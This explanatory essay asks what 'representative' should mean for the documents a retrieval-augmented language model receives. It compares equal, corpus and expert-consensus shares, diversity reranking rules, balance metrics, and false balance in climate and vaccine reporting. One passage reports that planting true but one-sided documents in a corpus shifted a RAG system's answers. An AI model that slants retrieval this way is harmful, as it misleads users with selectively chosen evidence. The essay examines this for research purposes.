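# What makes a retrieved evidence set representative: equal time, expert consensus or the corpus

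## What is a retrieved evidence set, and what would make it representative?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model, a program that produces text. The search engine picks out a few relevant documents from a collection, and the language model writes an answer with those documents as input. Chatbots that cite web pages work in roughly this way, as do many of the assistants that companies run over their own files.

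A retrieved evidence set is the few documents that a language model receives for one question. When the question has a settled, easily found answer, the mix of documents hardly matters as long as the set includes that answer. The mix matters more when documents disagree, for example about whether a drug works. A set from one camp will tend to produce that camp's answer, and a mixed set will tend to produce a different one. Somebody has to choose the mix or leave it to a ranking formula. It is reasonable to ask that the set be representative, but people can mean quite different things by that: equal room for each position, room in proportion to agreement among experts, or room in proportion to what the collection holds.

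### From corpus to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their corpus, the whole collection the system could search, was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A component called the retriever converted the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, then ranked the passages by how closely their numbers matched the question's. The system took the top few passages (five or ten during training), joined their text to the question and passed the result to a language model. Part of the appeal was that anyone who wanted answers based on newer facts could swap in a newer Wikipedia without retraining the model.

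Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give a textbook account of current practice in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A fast search retrieves a candidate pool, a ranked list much longer than the model will receive. A slower and more accurate program, the reranker, then scores each candidate against the question and sorts the list again, and the top of the new list becomes the evidence set. Their sample program fetches 200 candidates and keeps eight, and they advise practitioners to rerank the top 100 and send on six to twelve passages. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) gives three to five as a typical number. Each place in the evidence set is a slot, and passages that don't get one are dropped. The system in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for instance, discards every passage below the cut-off.

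*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose corpus starts from 51,898 documents. For each question, the system ranks 50 of them, treats the top 20 as the candidate pool and gives five to the model, or about one document in ten thousand.

This scarcity is partly a choice, since some language models can take in whole books at once and a designer could fill that space with search results. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain the case against this in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*. Every extra document raises the chance of including something useful, but it also adds noise that can end up in the answer, and models tend to overlook good material in the middle of a long input. Long inputs also cost more to process. Van Duijn and colleagues describe systems that let the model search again when the first results fall short, so the evidence set grows as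 the work goes on. Each round still keeps only a few results from a long list.

Relevance decides which documents get the slots. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), a paper on reranking, states the goal formally. The reranker gives each candidate one score, the system keeps the k candidates with the highest scores, and the designer tries to maximise this quantity:

recall at k = (relevant candidates in the top k) ÷ (relevant candidates in the pool)

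Nothing in the formula refers to stance, that is, whether a document supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated claim. Suppose the pool contains 40 relevant documents, 28 in favour of a claim and 12 against, and the model has ten slots. Ten documents in favour give a recall of 10/40. So do ten against, and so do five of each. A designer who watches only this number has no way to tell these sets apart. (Measures that register stance do exist, but somebody has to choose to use them.)

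### How true documents mislead

Selective retrieval means choosing true documents that favour one position and leaving out relevant ones that do not. Fact-checking the chosen documents would not detect this, because they are all true.

The clearest account of why this works comes from a philosophy of science paper, *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which studied the methods of the American tobacco industry. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. Part of the industry's strategy was to promote real findings from independent scientists that suited it. Weatherall and colleagues call this tactic selective sharing, and they built a simulation to see how far it could go without fraud.

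In the simulation, scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. At first they do not know which is better. In each round they run trials, share results with their neighbours in a network and update their degrees of belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers run no trials; they start out sceptical of the new treatment and update on what they hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results but forwards to the policy makers only those that happen to favour the old treatment.

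Such results are common. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and a study has ten patients, there is a 26% chance that fewer than five recover and an honestly conducted study points the wrong way. Twenty scientists who all test the new treatment will produce about five such studies every round, which is all the propagandist needs. Weatherall and colleagues found that, under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood.

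The effect shrinks when policy makers hear from a larger share of the scientists, when the new treatment is much better than the old one, and when studies are large (with 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way). A bigger scientific community does not generally help if policy makers keep listening to the same number of scientists, because more science also produces more stray results for the propagandist to pick from. If the same holds for search, enlarging the corpus without adding slots does not protect against one-sided selection and might make it worse.

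The comparison with RAG is imperfect. The simulated policy makers treat each result as though nobody had filtered it, and in the main version they count a result twice if it reaches them by two routes. Without the double counting, the propagandist was weaker, though the pattern remained. There is also little reason to think that a language model applies Bayes' rule to its evidence set. But the model, like the policy makers, receives only what was selected, with no record of what was left out.

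A retrieval system can also be selective without anybody intending it. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) follows one false claim through four versions of a fact-checking system. In each version, a language model writes imaginary documents about the claim, and the system then looks for real evidence that resembles them. The versions differed in the slant, if any, of the imaginary documents. Two versions correctly judged that the evidence refuted the claim, one found the evidence conflicting or cherry-picked, and one found too little evidence to decide. The top three pieces of evidence were nearly the same in all four versions, but the lists differed further down. The researchers picked this single example because the verdicts differed, so we can't tell from it how often the problem arises. Retrieval can also be slanted deliberately. When Yang and colleagues planted true but one-sided documents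 in their corpus, the answers moved towards the planted side.

*Truth and Deception* (2026), a paper on lying and persuasion, offers a usable test for when a true message has misled someone. The message has misled them if they would have acted differently knowing everything relevant. For RAG, the equivalent test is whether the answer would change if the model could weigh all the relevant documents instead of the chosen ten.

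On this view, representativeness looks like the remedy. Weatherall and colleagues attribute the harm to the sample rather than to any one study, and they conclude that policy makers need "a complete, unbiased sampling of studies". Ten documents cannot be complete, so the obvious fallback is to ask for an unbiased sample, a small set that can stand in for the large one.

### Meanings of "representative"

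Statisticians and political theorists have long argued over that idea of standing in. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the word "representativeness" through more than a century of use and found no single meaning.

In one sense, a representative set is a miniature of the whole it is drawn from. In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a population, an idea some of his colleagues considered dangerous. He pictured a large barrel and a small one. If samples from both, in every direction, show practically the same contents, one can study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every variable at once, so someone has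 to choose which ones to match. An evidence set might match the corpus on stance but differ greatly from it in date, country or quality of research.

Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper helped establish random sampling, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than to the sample. Under his approach, a sample can be disproportionate and still be usable if the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Evidence sets usually have no weights. If a model receives five documents for a position and five against it, nothing in the set shows that one side represents far more research than the other, unless the documents themselves include that information.

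Others use "representative" to mean coverage. The machine-learning researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini call a dataset "user-representative" when it holds equal numbers from each subgroup of users, which may require over-sampling the small ones. They worry that a system with too few examples of a group may work badly for its members, a problem that matching the population's proportions would not solve.

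"Representative" can also mean typical, but calling a case typical requires first deciding what is normal. Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, their study of Muncie, Indiana, in 1929, and newspapers and churches received it as a portrait of America. The Lynds had looked for a city as representative as possible of American life, but also for a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual in an industrial city. They left the town's Black residents out of their results.

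Finally, a representative in politics may be a delegate who acts for others without resembling them. Chasalow and Levy give an agricultural example. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, whom it valued for their good judgement about harvests in their area. They were useful because they were not average farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, and it then mattered a great deal whether those who replied were a fair sample. In an evidence set, the closest equivalent to a crop reporter is probably a systematic review or an expert body's report, which is included because it summarises hundreds of studies.

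Chasalow and Levy do not choose a single meaning of "representative". They advise using the word sparingly because it "can rarely stand alone", so the speaker has to add what the thing is representative of and in what respect. They note that in machine learning a "representative set" often means a good summary of one particular dataset, which need not reflect the world outside it. This is a real risk for retrieval, because a set can accurately reflect the corpus when the corpus itself is a poor guide to the state of knowledge.

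### Three standards and ten slots

The main proposals for a representative evidence set differ in what they think the set should represent. The equal-share standard gives each position the same number of slots, so the set represents the list of positions, and being representative means covering them all. The corpus-share standard represents the collection by giving each position slots in proportion to its share of the relevant documents in the corpus. The consensus-share standard gives each position slots in proportion to its support among relevant experts, so the set represents a group of people, and the documents stand in for them.

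Suppose a question has two positions, A and B. Relevant experts split 97 to 3 in favour of A, but the relevant documents in the corpus split 70 to 30, perhaps because B's few supporters write a great deal and reporters like to cover disputes. The model has ten slots for documents. Multiplying the ten slots by each share gives the following:

| Standard | Shares of A and B | Exact slots | Whole documents |
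|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 50% and 50% | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Corpus share | 70% and 30% | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Consensus share | 97% and 3% | 9.7 and 0.3 | 10 and 0 |

A reader relying only on the evidence set would conclude from the equal-share version that the field is evenly divided, and from the consensus-share version that nobody holds B. Each of these sets is representative of something, but a plain relevance ranking might match none of them, because it selects whatever best fits the question.

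The zero in the last row comes from rounding, since B's share of ten slots is only 0.3 of a document. B's share reaches a full document at 34 slots (0.03 × 34 = 1.02). A designer who rounds to the nearest whole number would give B one document at 17 slots (0.03 × 17 = 0.51), making the split 16 to 1. The pipelines described above use between three and twelve slots, so the consensus-share standard with ordinary rounding excludes a 3% view from all of them. With ten slots it excludes any view below 5%, and with five slots any view below 10%.

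*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which is about how AI systems should handle political questions, derives the same threshold from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k sides, a like-minded group is guaranteed a place if it makes up at least 1/k of the population. A 3% group is therefore guaranteed a place once there is room for 34 sides. The population here is the public, however, and the rule counts how many people hold a view regardless of how plausible the view is.

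Reserving one of the ten slots for B gives it 10% of the set, more than three times its share of the experts. A set of ten documents can't match that share, because B's portion can't fall between 0% and 10%.

A program could also fill each slot by a lottery that picks a document for A 97% of the time, so that over many runs B would get its 3% on average. This resembles Neyman's idea, since the method is representative even though no single set is. But a user who asks once sees only one set, and about 74% of the sets would contain nothing for B, about 23% would contain one document for B, and the rest would contain two or more. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who observed in 1939 that long-run accuracy is little comfort to someone who gets a poor draw.

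The example is simplified in assuming that every document takes a side, since many are neutral or report both views. It also treats experts and documents as interchangeable units, although one researcher may write forty papers and another none. The figures of 97 and 70 depend on earlier decisions about which experts and documents count as relevant, and people who disagree about A and B will often disagree about those decisions too.

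### Coverage, proportion and correctness

People disagree over the standards partly because they want the same ten documents to serve different purposes. They may want the set to give the model at least one document for each view worth knowing about, to show the proportions in which support divides among the views, or to support a correct answer.

In the example, none of the three sets meets all these aims. The 5–5 set covers both positions but badly misrepresents how experts divide. The 10–0 set comes within three percentage points of the expert split but leaves out B. The 7–3 set covers both positions and accurately reflects the proportion of documents supporting each, but a reader could easily mistake that for the proportion of experts.

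A similar problem arises in online deliberation, where a few real opinions are chosen to stand for many. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing them. Methods that aim for diversity covered the range of opinion well but did not guarantee proportional representation, while methods that favour broadly acceptable opinions could miss minority views. Methods designed for proportional representation still covered much of the range.

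Supporting a correct answer is a different demand, because it depends on what the documents contain and how good they are. If A is true, ten press releases in favour of A would lead the model to the right answer for poor reasons, and one careful review of the research might be more useful than all ten. If A and B are rival views about whether a tax is fair, there may be no correct answer to support, so coverage is the more sensible aim. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* records the objection that perhaps an AI system should not offer several perspectives when a question has a clear factual answer.

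Designers cannot rely on the model alone to sort good evidence from bad. Wang and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which language models relied heavily on retrieved text whether or not it was true. Training does give a model some independence from the evidence set. In one test by Lewis and colleagues, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer, and today's models have much more stored knowledge. But stored knowledge is least likely to help with recent or specialised questions, which are a main reason for using retrieval. On such a question, seven opinion columns for A and three large clinical trials for B would match a 70–30 corpus exactly, but a model that counted sources would give the worse-supported answer.

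## How do retrieval methods build and score a balanced set?

Since the late 1990s, search engineers have developed rules for choosing a varied set of documents and metrics for scoring one, and a RAG designer can use both. However, they built most of these tools for topics rather than stances, and each tool relies on an assumption about what the set should represent that is often easy to miss.

### Penalising repetition

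Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a simple rule called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It fills the slots one at a time. For each slot, the program scores every remaining candidate D, and the highest score wins:

score(D) = λ × sim(D, question) − (1 − λ) × max sim(D, documents already chosen)

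Here sim measures how similar two texts are, and max gives D's similarity to the already chosen document it most resembles. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule ranks by relevance alone, and at 0 it ranks only by difference from earlier choices. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested about 0.3 for surveying a subject and about 0.7 for concentrating on part of it. Their evidence from users was thin. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over relevance ranking for a search task. Their case was stronger for news stories, which repeat the same background paragraphs.

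The similarity measure can miss differences in stance, because the word "not" reverses a document's stance but may barely change its similarity to other documents. Suppose the first slot has gone to a report that a drug lowers blood pressure. The remaining candidates are a report, in almost the same words, that the drug does not lower blood pressure, and a patient's enthusiastic account of taking it. With λ = 0.5 and invented but plausible numbers, the opposing report has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first document, so it scores 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025. The patient's account has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5, so it scores 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 and takes the slot. The set now holds two documents in favour of the drug and none against.

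In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) tested MMR on eight combinations of search method and corpus. They assembled 3,208 contentious questions, such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", listed two or more perspectives on each, and checked whether the top five documents covered every listed perspective. MMR raised the share of questions with full coverage in four of the eight combinations, at best from 30.6% to 33.6%. In the worst case, the share fell from 3.9% to 2.6%. In all eight, MMR reduced the share of retrieved documents that contained any listed perspective. Chen and Choi attribute this to the way texts can differ in meaning without differing in perspective.

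MMR has no target shares, so it is not based on any of the three standards. It conflicts with the corpus-share standard, under which thirty copies of a press release count thirty times, because MMR would push most of the copies down the list. That seems right for press releases but wrong for ten independent trials that report the same result in the same format, since replication is a reason to believe a result and MMR penalizes it as redundancy.

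A designer who wants equal shares can get them more directly, for example by setting a stance quota of two documents for, two against and one neutral. In a similar approach, Chen and Choi had a language model write several perspectives on the question, searched for each one separately, and took the top document from each set of results in turn. This improved coverage in six of the eight combinations. Taking turns gives each perspective an equal share, but the language model determines which perspectives are included.

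### Slots as parliamentary seats

Electoral systems divide a limited number of seats among parties in proportion to votes, and Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, applied the same arithmetic to search results. Each slot is a seat, and each aspect of the query is a party. For every seat, the program computes a quotient for each party:

quotient = votes ÷ (2 × seats already won + 1)

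The party with the highest quotient takes the seat and supplies its best document. This is the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses in its elections.

With the 70–30 corpus split from the ten-slot example, position A starts with a quotient of 70 and wins the first slot, which cuts its quotient to 70 ÷ 3 = 23.3. Position B wins the second slot with 30 and drops to 10. A then wins the third slot with 23.3 and the fourth with 14. After ten slots, A has seven and B has three. With the expert split of 97 to 3, A's quotient stays above B's until A has won 16 slots, so B's first document appears in 17th place. With equal votes, each position gets five of the ten slots.

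The same procedure can serve any of the three standards, depending on what counts as a vote. Dang and Croft define an aspect's popularity as the percentage of documents about the query that cover it, which fits the corpus standard. If 90% of the documents about "java" concern the programming language and 10% the island, they want nine results on the language and one on the island. But their test data, 98 queries from two rounds of a public search-engine evaluation, had no popularity figures. Their main experiments therefore gave every aspect the same weight, so the results are evidence about equal shares rather than the proportional shares they argue for. On their own measure of proportionality, their better method scored 0.477 with the evaluators' list of aspects, against 0.401 for the unmodified ranking and 0.402 for MMR.

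The simple version of the method assigns each document to a single aspect. The improved version estimates how relevant a document is to every aspect, favours documents that are relevant to several, and divides each document's place in the results among the aspects it covers. A similar method would suit contested questions, where a review article may set out both sides, but it would have to estimate stance. Dang and Croft estimated relevance to topics, and a page attacking a claim is usually on the same topic as a page defending it.

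Their failure analysis is more relevant to minority views than the headline scores are. When the original search had found no relevant document for an aspect, the method still reserved a slot for that aspect and filled it with an irrelevant page. On queries where the candidate pool covered fewer than half the aspects, the proportional methods worsened more results than they improved. Reserving a slot for a rare position carries the same risk, because the best available document for that position may be poor.

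Sarwar, Addanki and Montazeralghaem later used linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to maximise relevance while keeping topics in proportion. One version improved on Dang and Croft's method by 5.5% on a common diversity metric. This version achieves the right proportions only on average, as does the lottery described earlier.

### When can a small group claim a slot?

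In *Proportional Rankings*, Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016) considered how to rank results when nobody knows in advance how many a person will use. They wanted the results to be roughly proportional wherever the person stops, whether after the top three or the top twenty. In their example, 50% of the people who search for "Armstrong" want Neil, 30% want Lance and 20% want Louis. Ranking pages by popularity alone would put every page about Neil ahead of any page about Lance or Louis.

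One rule they studied counts a person's first satisfactory result as worth 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on, and always adds the result that raises the total most. On the Armstrong query, this gives Neil, Lance, Neil, Louis, Neil, Lance, Neil, and then one more page for each of the three. The top ten splits 5–3–2, as it should. But proportional rules can differ on when a small view first appears. With a 97–3 split, this rule first includes position B in 33rd place, while Sainte-Laguë includes it in 17th.

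Skowron and colleagues also defined what a group can reasonably demand from the top k places:

justifiable demand = the smaller of ⌊group's share × k⌋ and the number of results that all its members approve

The brackets mean rounding down. A group with 25% of the voters and three results in common can demand one place in the top four, two in the top eight and three in the top twelve. A group with 3% of the voters can't demand any of the top ten places, because 0.03 × 10 rounds down to zero. These demands can conflict. Skowron and colleagues give an example with six voters and three options where no ranking satisfies every group, and prove that deciding whether there is one that does is computationally hard in general.

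Justified representation is a weaker guarantee from the same theory. If at least 1/k of the population approves of the same candidate, at least one of those people must approve of something in the chosen set of k. Here too, a 3% view is not guaranteed any of ten slots. The condition also guarantees little to the majority. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* includes a case with seven places in which two very popular opinions could satisfy the condition by themselves, leaving the other five places unconstrained. In the ten-slot example, with the experts as voters, a set with one document for A and nine for B would pass.

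Stronger versions close this gap. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (Boehmer, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual hierarchy, in which a group that makes up ℓ/k of the population and agrees on at least ℓ candidates can claim ℓ of the k places. If everyone who holds A approves every document for A, the 97% group qualifies for nine of the ten places but not the tenth, which would require 100%. Both 10–0 and 9–1 satisfy the rule, while 7–3 and 5–5 violate it. Formal proportionality among experts therefore permits giving B one place but does not require it.

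None of these guarantees covers document quality, so a group's place may go to the worst document it approves. Boehmer and colleagues, who mention document retrieval as one application, give each candidate a quality score and study how much total quality is lost by requiring proportionality. This loss can be severe. Suppose ten groups each hold 10% of the votes, one group's documents all have a quality of 1, and everyone else's are close to 0. Choosing ten documents purely on quality gives a total of 10, but choosing one per group gives about 1.

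Their remedy is to scale a group's claim by the quality of the candidates it agrees on. There is always a set that respects these reduced claims and keeps three quarters of the best possible total quality. In their retrieval example, quality means relevance to the query. If a designer scored the strength of the research instead, the rule would come closer to the weight of evidence than any count of experts or documents does, but someone would still have to judge that strength.

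### What the metrics compare a set with

A metric for balance needs a reference point, a mix that counts as perfect. Early work mostly took it from the search results themselves. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapted measures that researchers had developed to check, for instance, whether a ranking of job candidates favours one gender. These rest on statistical parity, which here means that a document's viewpoint has no influence on its position. The simplest is normalized discounted difference. At each rank i, it compares the share of a chosen viewpoint in the top i documents with its share in the whole list:

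nDD = (1/Z) × Σ |share in top i − share in whole list| ÷ log₂(i + 1)

The sum runs over all ranks, the logarithm gives early ranks more weight, and Z scales the result so that the most unfair ordering scores 1. Other versions replace the difference with a ratio or with a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. One of these versions can handle all seven points at once on a scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting.

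Draws and colleagues tested the metrics on simulated rankings of 700 viewpoint labels, with 1,000 rankings for each degree of bias. All the metrics rose with the bias. Normalized discounted difference averaged about 0.08 for unbiased rankings and 1 when the minority viewpoint filled the top places. When the minority viewpoint sank to the bottom, it averaged only 0.55 to 0.85, with lower scores for smaller minorities. The metric is therefore less sensitive to bias against a minority viewpoint, which is the bias a worried designer would most want to catch.

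Parity compares a position's share of the top ten with its share of the whole ranked list, so it is a corpus-share standard only if the list reflects the corpus. If a search misses position B entirely, B's share is zero in both, and the measured difference is also zero.

Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, objected that parity is only one idea of diversity and replaced it with a fixed ideal, so the reference point no longer depends on what the search engine found. Their metric, normalized discounted viewpoint bias, averages a list's distances from three ideals: a mean stance of zero, equal shares of all seven stances, and a balanced range of reasons (economic, moral and so on) behind each stance. They justify this equal-share standard by appeal to deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should reason together after hearing all sides.

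They applied it to 30 lists of 50 results from two search engines, on atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms. The lists scored between 0.20 and 0.53, where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst. Most leaned towards the supporting side, and neutrally worded queries often did no better than loaded ones. Reordering the results by stance and reason cut the average score for the top ten from 0.47 to 0.35, and drawing on every result found for the topic cut it to 0.29.

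A very small set cannot reach zero on this metric, since five documents can cover at most five of the seven stances. A more serious limit is that the metric rewards representing all viewpoints equally, which Draws and colleagues warn may harm people on health questions where only one view is scientifically correct. They deliberately picked questions that science cannot answer.

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), a framework designed for news recommendation, lets whoever runs the system choose the target mix. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the recommended mix and the target, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Vrijenhoek and colleagues link the choice of target to theories of democracy. For a deliberative outlet, the target is equal representation. For a participatory outlet, which aims to inform citizens about the society they live in, it is viewpoints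 in proportion to how often they occur. For a critical outlet, which aims to challenge the status quo, it is the inverse, so that the rarest views get the most room. Vrijenhoek and colleagues state that no gold standard exists and that a higher score is not necessarily better or worse.

Their results show why. On reading logs from Microsoft's news site, four modern recommendation algorithms scored 0.12 to 0.14 for divergence from the viewpoints in the available articles, and random selection scored 0.26. An outlet that wanted to mirror its supply would prefer the algorithms, while one that wanted to depart from it would not. (The viewpoint data were crude: the software counted mentions of politicians and parties, which is some way from detecting stance.)

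RADio also weights each document by one divided by its rank, because people tend to read from the top. With ten documents, the first carries 34% of the total weight and the last 3.4%. A 9–1 set with B's document in last place gives B a weighted share of 3.4%, very close to the 3% of experts who support it. The same document in first place would give B 34%. The weighting may suit language models less well than people reading news, because the models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input.

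Chen and Choi's benchmark uses a cruder test. When a question's list has no more than k perspectives, a set of k documents scores 1 if it contains all of them and 0 if it misses any. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. The reference point is the list, and the test assumes coverage, meaning that each perspective deserves at least one document. Extra documents don't raise the score. In the ten-slot example, 5–5, 7–3, 9–1 and 1–9 would all score 1, and 10–0 would score 0.

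The search methods failed even this undemanding test most of the time. The best method covered every perspective in its top five documents for about 40% of the questions. The corpus usually contained documents for every perspective, so it was not the main obstacle. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 documents from several methods, the pool from a large web collection covered every perspective for 89% of questions, against 63% for Wikipedia. When the top five documents missed one side, it was more often the opposing side. Phrasing the query as a statement of one view retrieved more documents for that view.

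All these scores depend on a person or program labelling the documents. Chen and Choi's automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, about as often as a second human did (85%). That is respectable for comparing systems over thousands of questions, but a 12% error rate means roughly one wrong label in a set of ten documents, enough to turn a 9–1 split into 10–0.

### One example, three targets

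Total variation distance shows how much depends on the reference point. It adds up the gaps between a set's shares and the target's shares and halves the result, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. With two positions, it is simply the gap in A's share. For the 7–3 set and the expert target of 97–3, for example, it is 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. The three candidate sets from the ten-slot example score as follows:

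| Target (A–B) | 5–5 set | 7–3 set | 10–0 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share (50–50) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Corpus share (70–30) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Consensus share (97–3) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Each set ranks first under one target, and 5–5 and 10–0 each go from best to worst as the target changes. Computing the distance more carefully doesn't settle which target to use. When a paper reports that a method "improves balance", the result depends on the target used, so readers need to know the target to interpret the number.

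The distance formula can also affect the ranking, mainly through how it treats a missing view. Under the expert target, Jensen–Shannon divergence puts 10–0 closest, as in the table. Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure that several of these papers also use, can put it last. Computed from the target to the set, it is 0.36 for 7–3, 0.81 for 5–5 and infinite for 10–0, because the 10–0 set omits a view that the target includes. Programmers avoid the infinity by blending a little of the target into the set, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues do, but the ranking then depends on how much they blend in. The 10–0 set ranks first with one part in a thousand, second with one part in a million, and last with one part in a billion, behind the 5–5 set, which gives half its slots to a view held by 3% of experts.

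## What did equal time do to reporting on climate and vaccines?

Journalists used an equal-share standard long before search engineers did. In 1989 the media scholar Robert Entman described balance as presenting the views of legitimate spokespeople on each side of any significant dispute and giving both sides roughly equal attention. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, used this definition in a count of American newspaper coverage of climate change. Other researchers have since repeated the count and tested how balanced articles affect readers. Their results show how equal shares can affect an audience when experts are not evenly split, although all the audiences were human.

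### What balance was for

Balance was a visible sign that a newspaper was not taking sides. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, trace the norm to when journalism became a profession and set itself apart from the partisan press. Balance also limited the influence of reporters' own opinions, since they had to find a spokesperson even for a side they disliked. Ross Gelbspan, a severe critic of climate coverage, still considered the rule a fundamental check on biased reporting about political and social questions.

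Balance also had a practical use. The communication researchers Dunwoody and Peters pointed out in 1992 that a typical journalist, even one with scientific training, has neither the time nor the expertise to check scientific claims. They called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter on deadline who can't tell which of two scientists is right can at least avoid backing the wrong one by presenting both.

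These reasons apply to some extent in science too. Experts are sometimes wrong, and a few have worked for employers with a stake in the result, as the tobacco industry's researchers did. But the rule doesn't account for how much support each side has. The sociologist Herbert Gans observed in 1979 that journalists usually look for the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions and then present "both sides", so a small group can be included because it is vocal. Gelbspan complained that, on a scientific question, this format implies that the two sides have equal scientific weight.

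### Counting climate stories

Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 news stories about global warming from four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, from 1988 to 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Just over half of those 340 (52.65%) gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural variation could explain everything. Another 35.29% included both views but emphasised human causes, 6.18% emphasised doubts about human causes, and 5.88% presented only human causes.

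Boykoff and Boykoff compared news coverage with expert consensus, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as their benchmark. They accepted that dissent would still appear in the news, and judged that the 35% of stories that reported both views but emphasised human causes came closest to the science.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human causes of climate change, in line with scientific opinion at the time. From 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment report, coverage differed significantly from the science in every year up to 2002, even as the IPCC grew more confident. Balanced coverage therefore did not simply reflect scientific uncertainty. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change in coverage to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became prominent in the news.

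Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do about climate change. In 78.20% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, which is less convincing. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, agrees that there was a problem with how journalists described the science, but argues that the paper confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. Climate scientists can establish what is warming the planet, but not who should pay to stop it. Equal attention to rival policies may therefore have served readers well.

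People still cite the 2004 paper as evidence about current coverage, but coverage has changed a great deal since then. McAllister and colleagues analysed 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that addressed the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) accurately reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (5.6%) treated human and natural causes as equal, and 113 (4.2%) denied or played down the human role. The accurate share was lowest in 2010 (81.8%), after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015 (96.3%).

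The 53% and 5.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the later study covered a different set of newspapers and included letters and editorials. It also counted as accurate some articles that took human-caused warming for granted, such as a report on a senator's plans for an emissions bill. But both studies included the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and in the later one only 6.9% of relevant articles in the *Times* and 3.9% in the *Post* were balanced in this misleading way.

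Accuracy varied more between newspapers than between years. The share of accurate articles was 97.4% at the *Toronto Star* and 70.8% at Canada's *National Post*. At the *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail* (including its Sunday edition), articles that denied or played down human causes of climate change outnumbered falsely balanced ones by about two to one. One-sided articles were therefore a bigger problem at these two papers than false balance.

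Sceptics remained in the news in other ways. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Brüggemann and Engesser, who found that journalists had moved towards quoting contrarians and then dismissing their claims. They also cite Wetts, who found in 2020 that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those calling for it. A count of balanced articles can miss this kind of imbalance in who gets covered at all.

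### Vaccines and the BBC

The supposed link between vaccines and autism received similar treatment. In Britain, the scare followed a 1998 paper about the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The geneticist Steve Jones describes the consequences in his independent assessment for the *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), published by the BBC Trust, then the BBC's oversight body. He cites a survey from the height of the panic, when experts had already thoroughly discredited the link. Most people thought there must be equal evidence for both sides because both sides had received equal time in the media. Vaccination rates fell sharply, and in 2011 they were still below the level that protects a whole population.

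The survey is good evidence that people drew the wrong conclusion from equal time. It is weaker evidence about what caused the fall in vaccination, because newspapers and campaigners also ran one-sided, alarming stories that could have frightened parents just as much.

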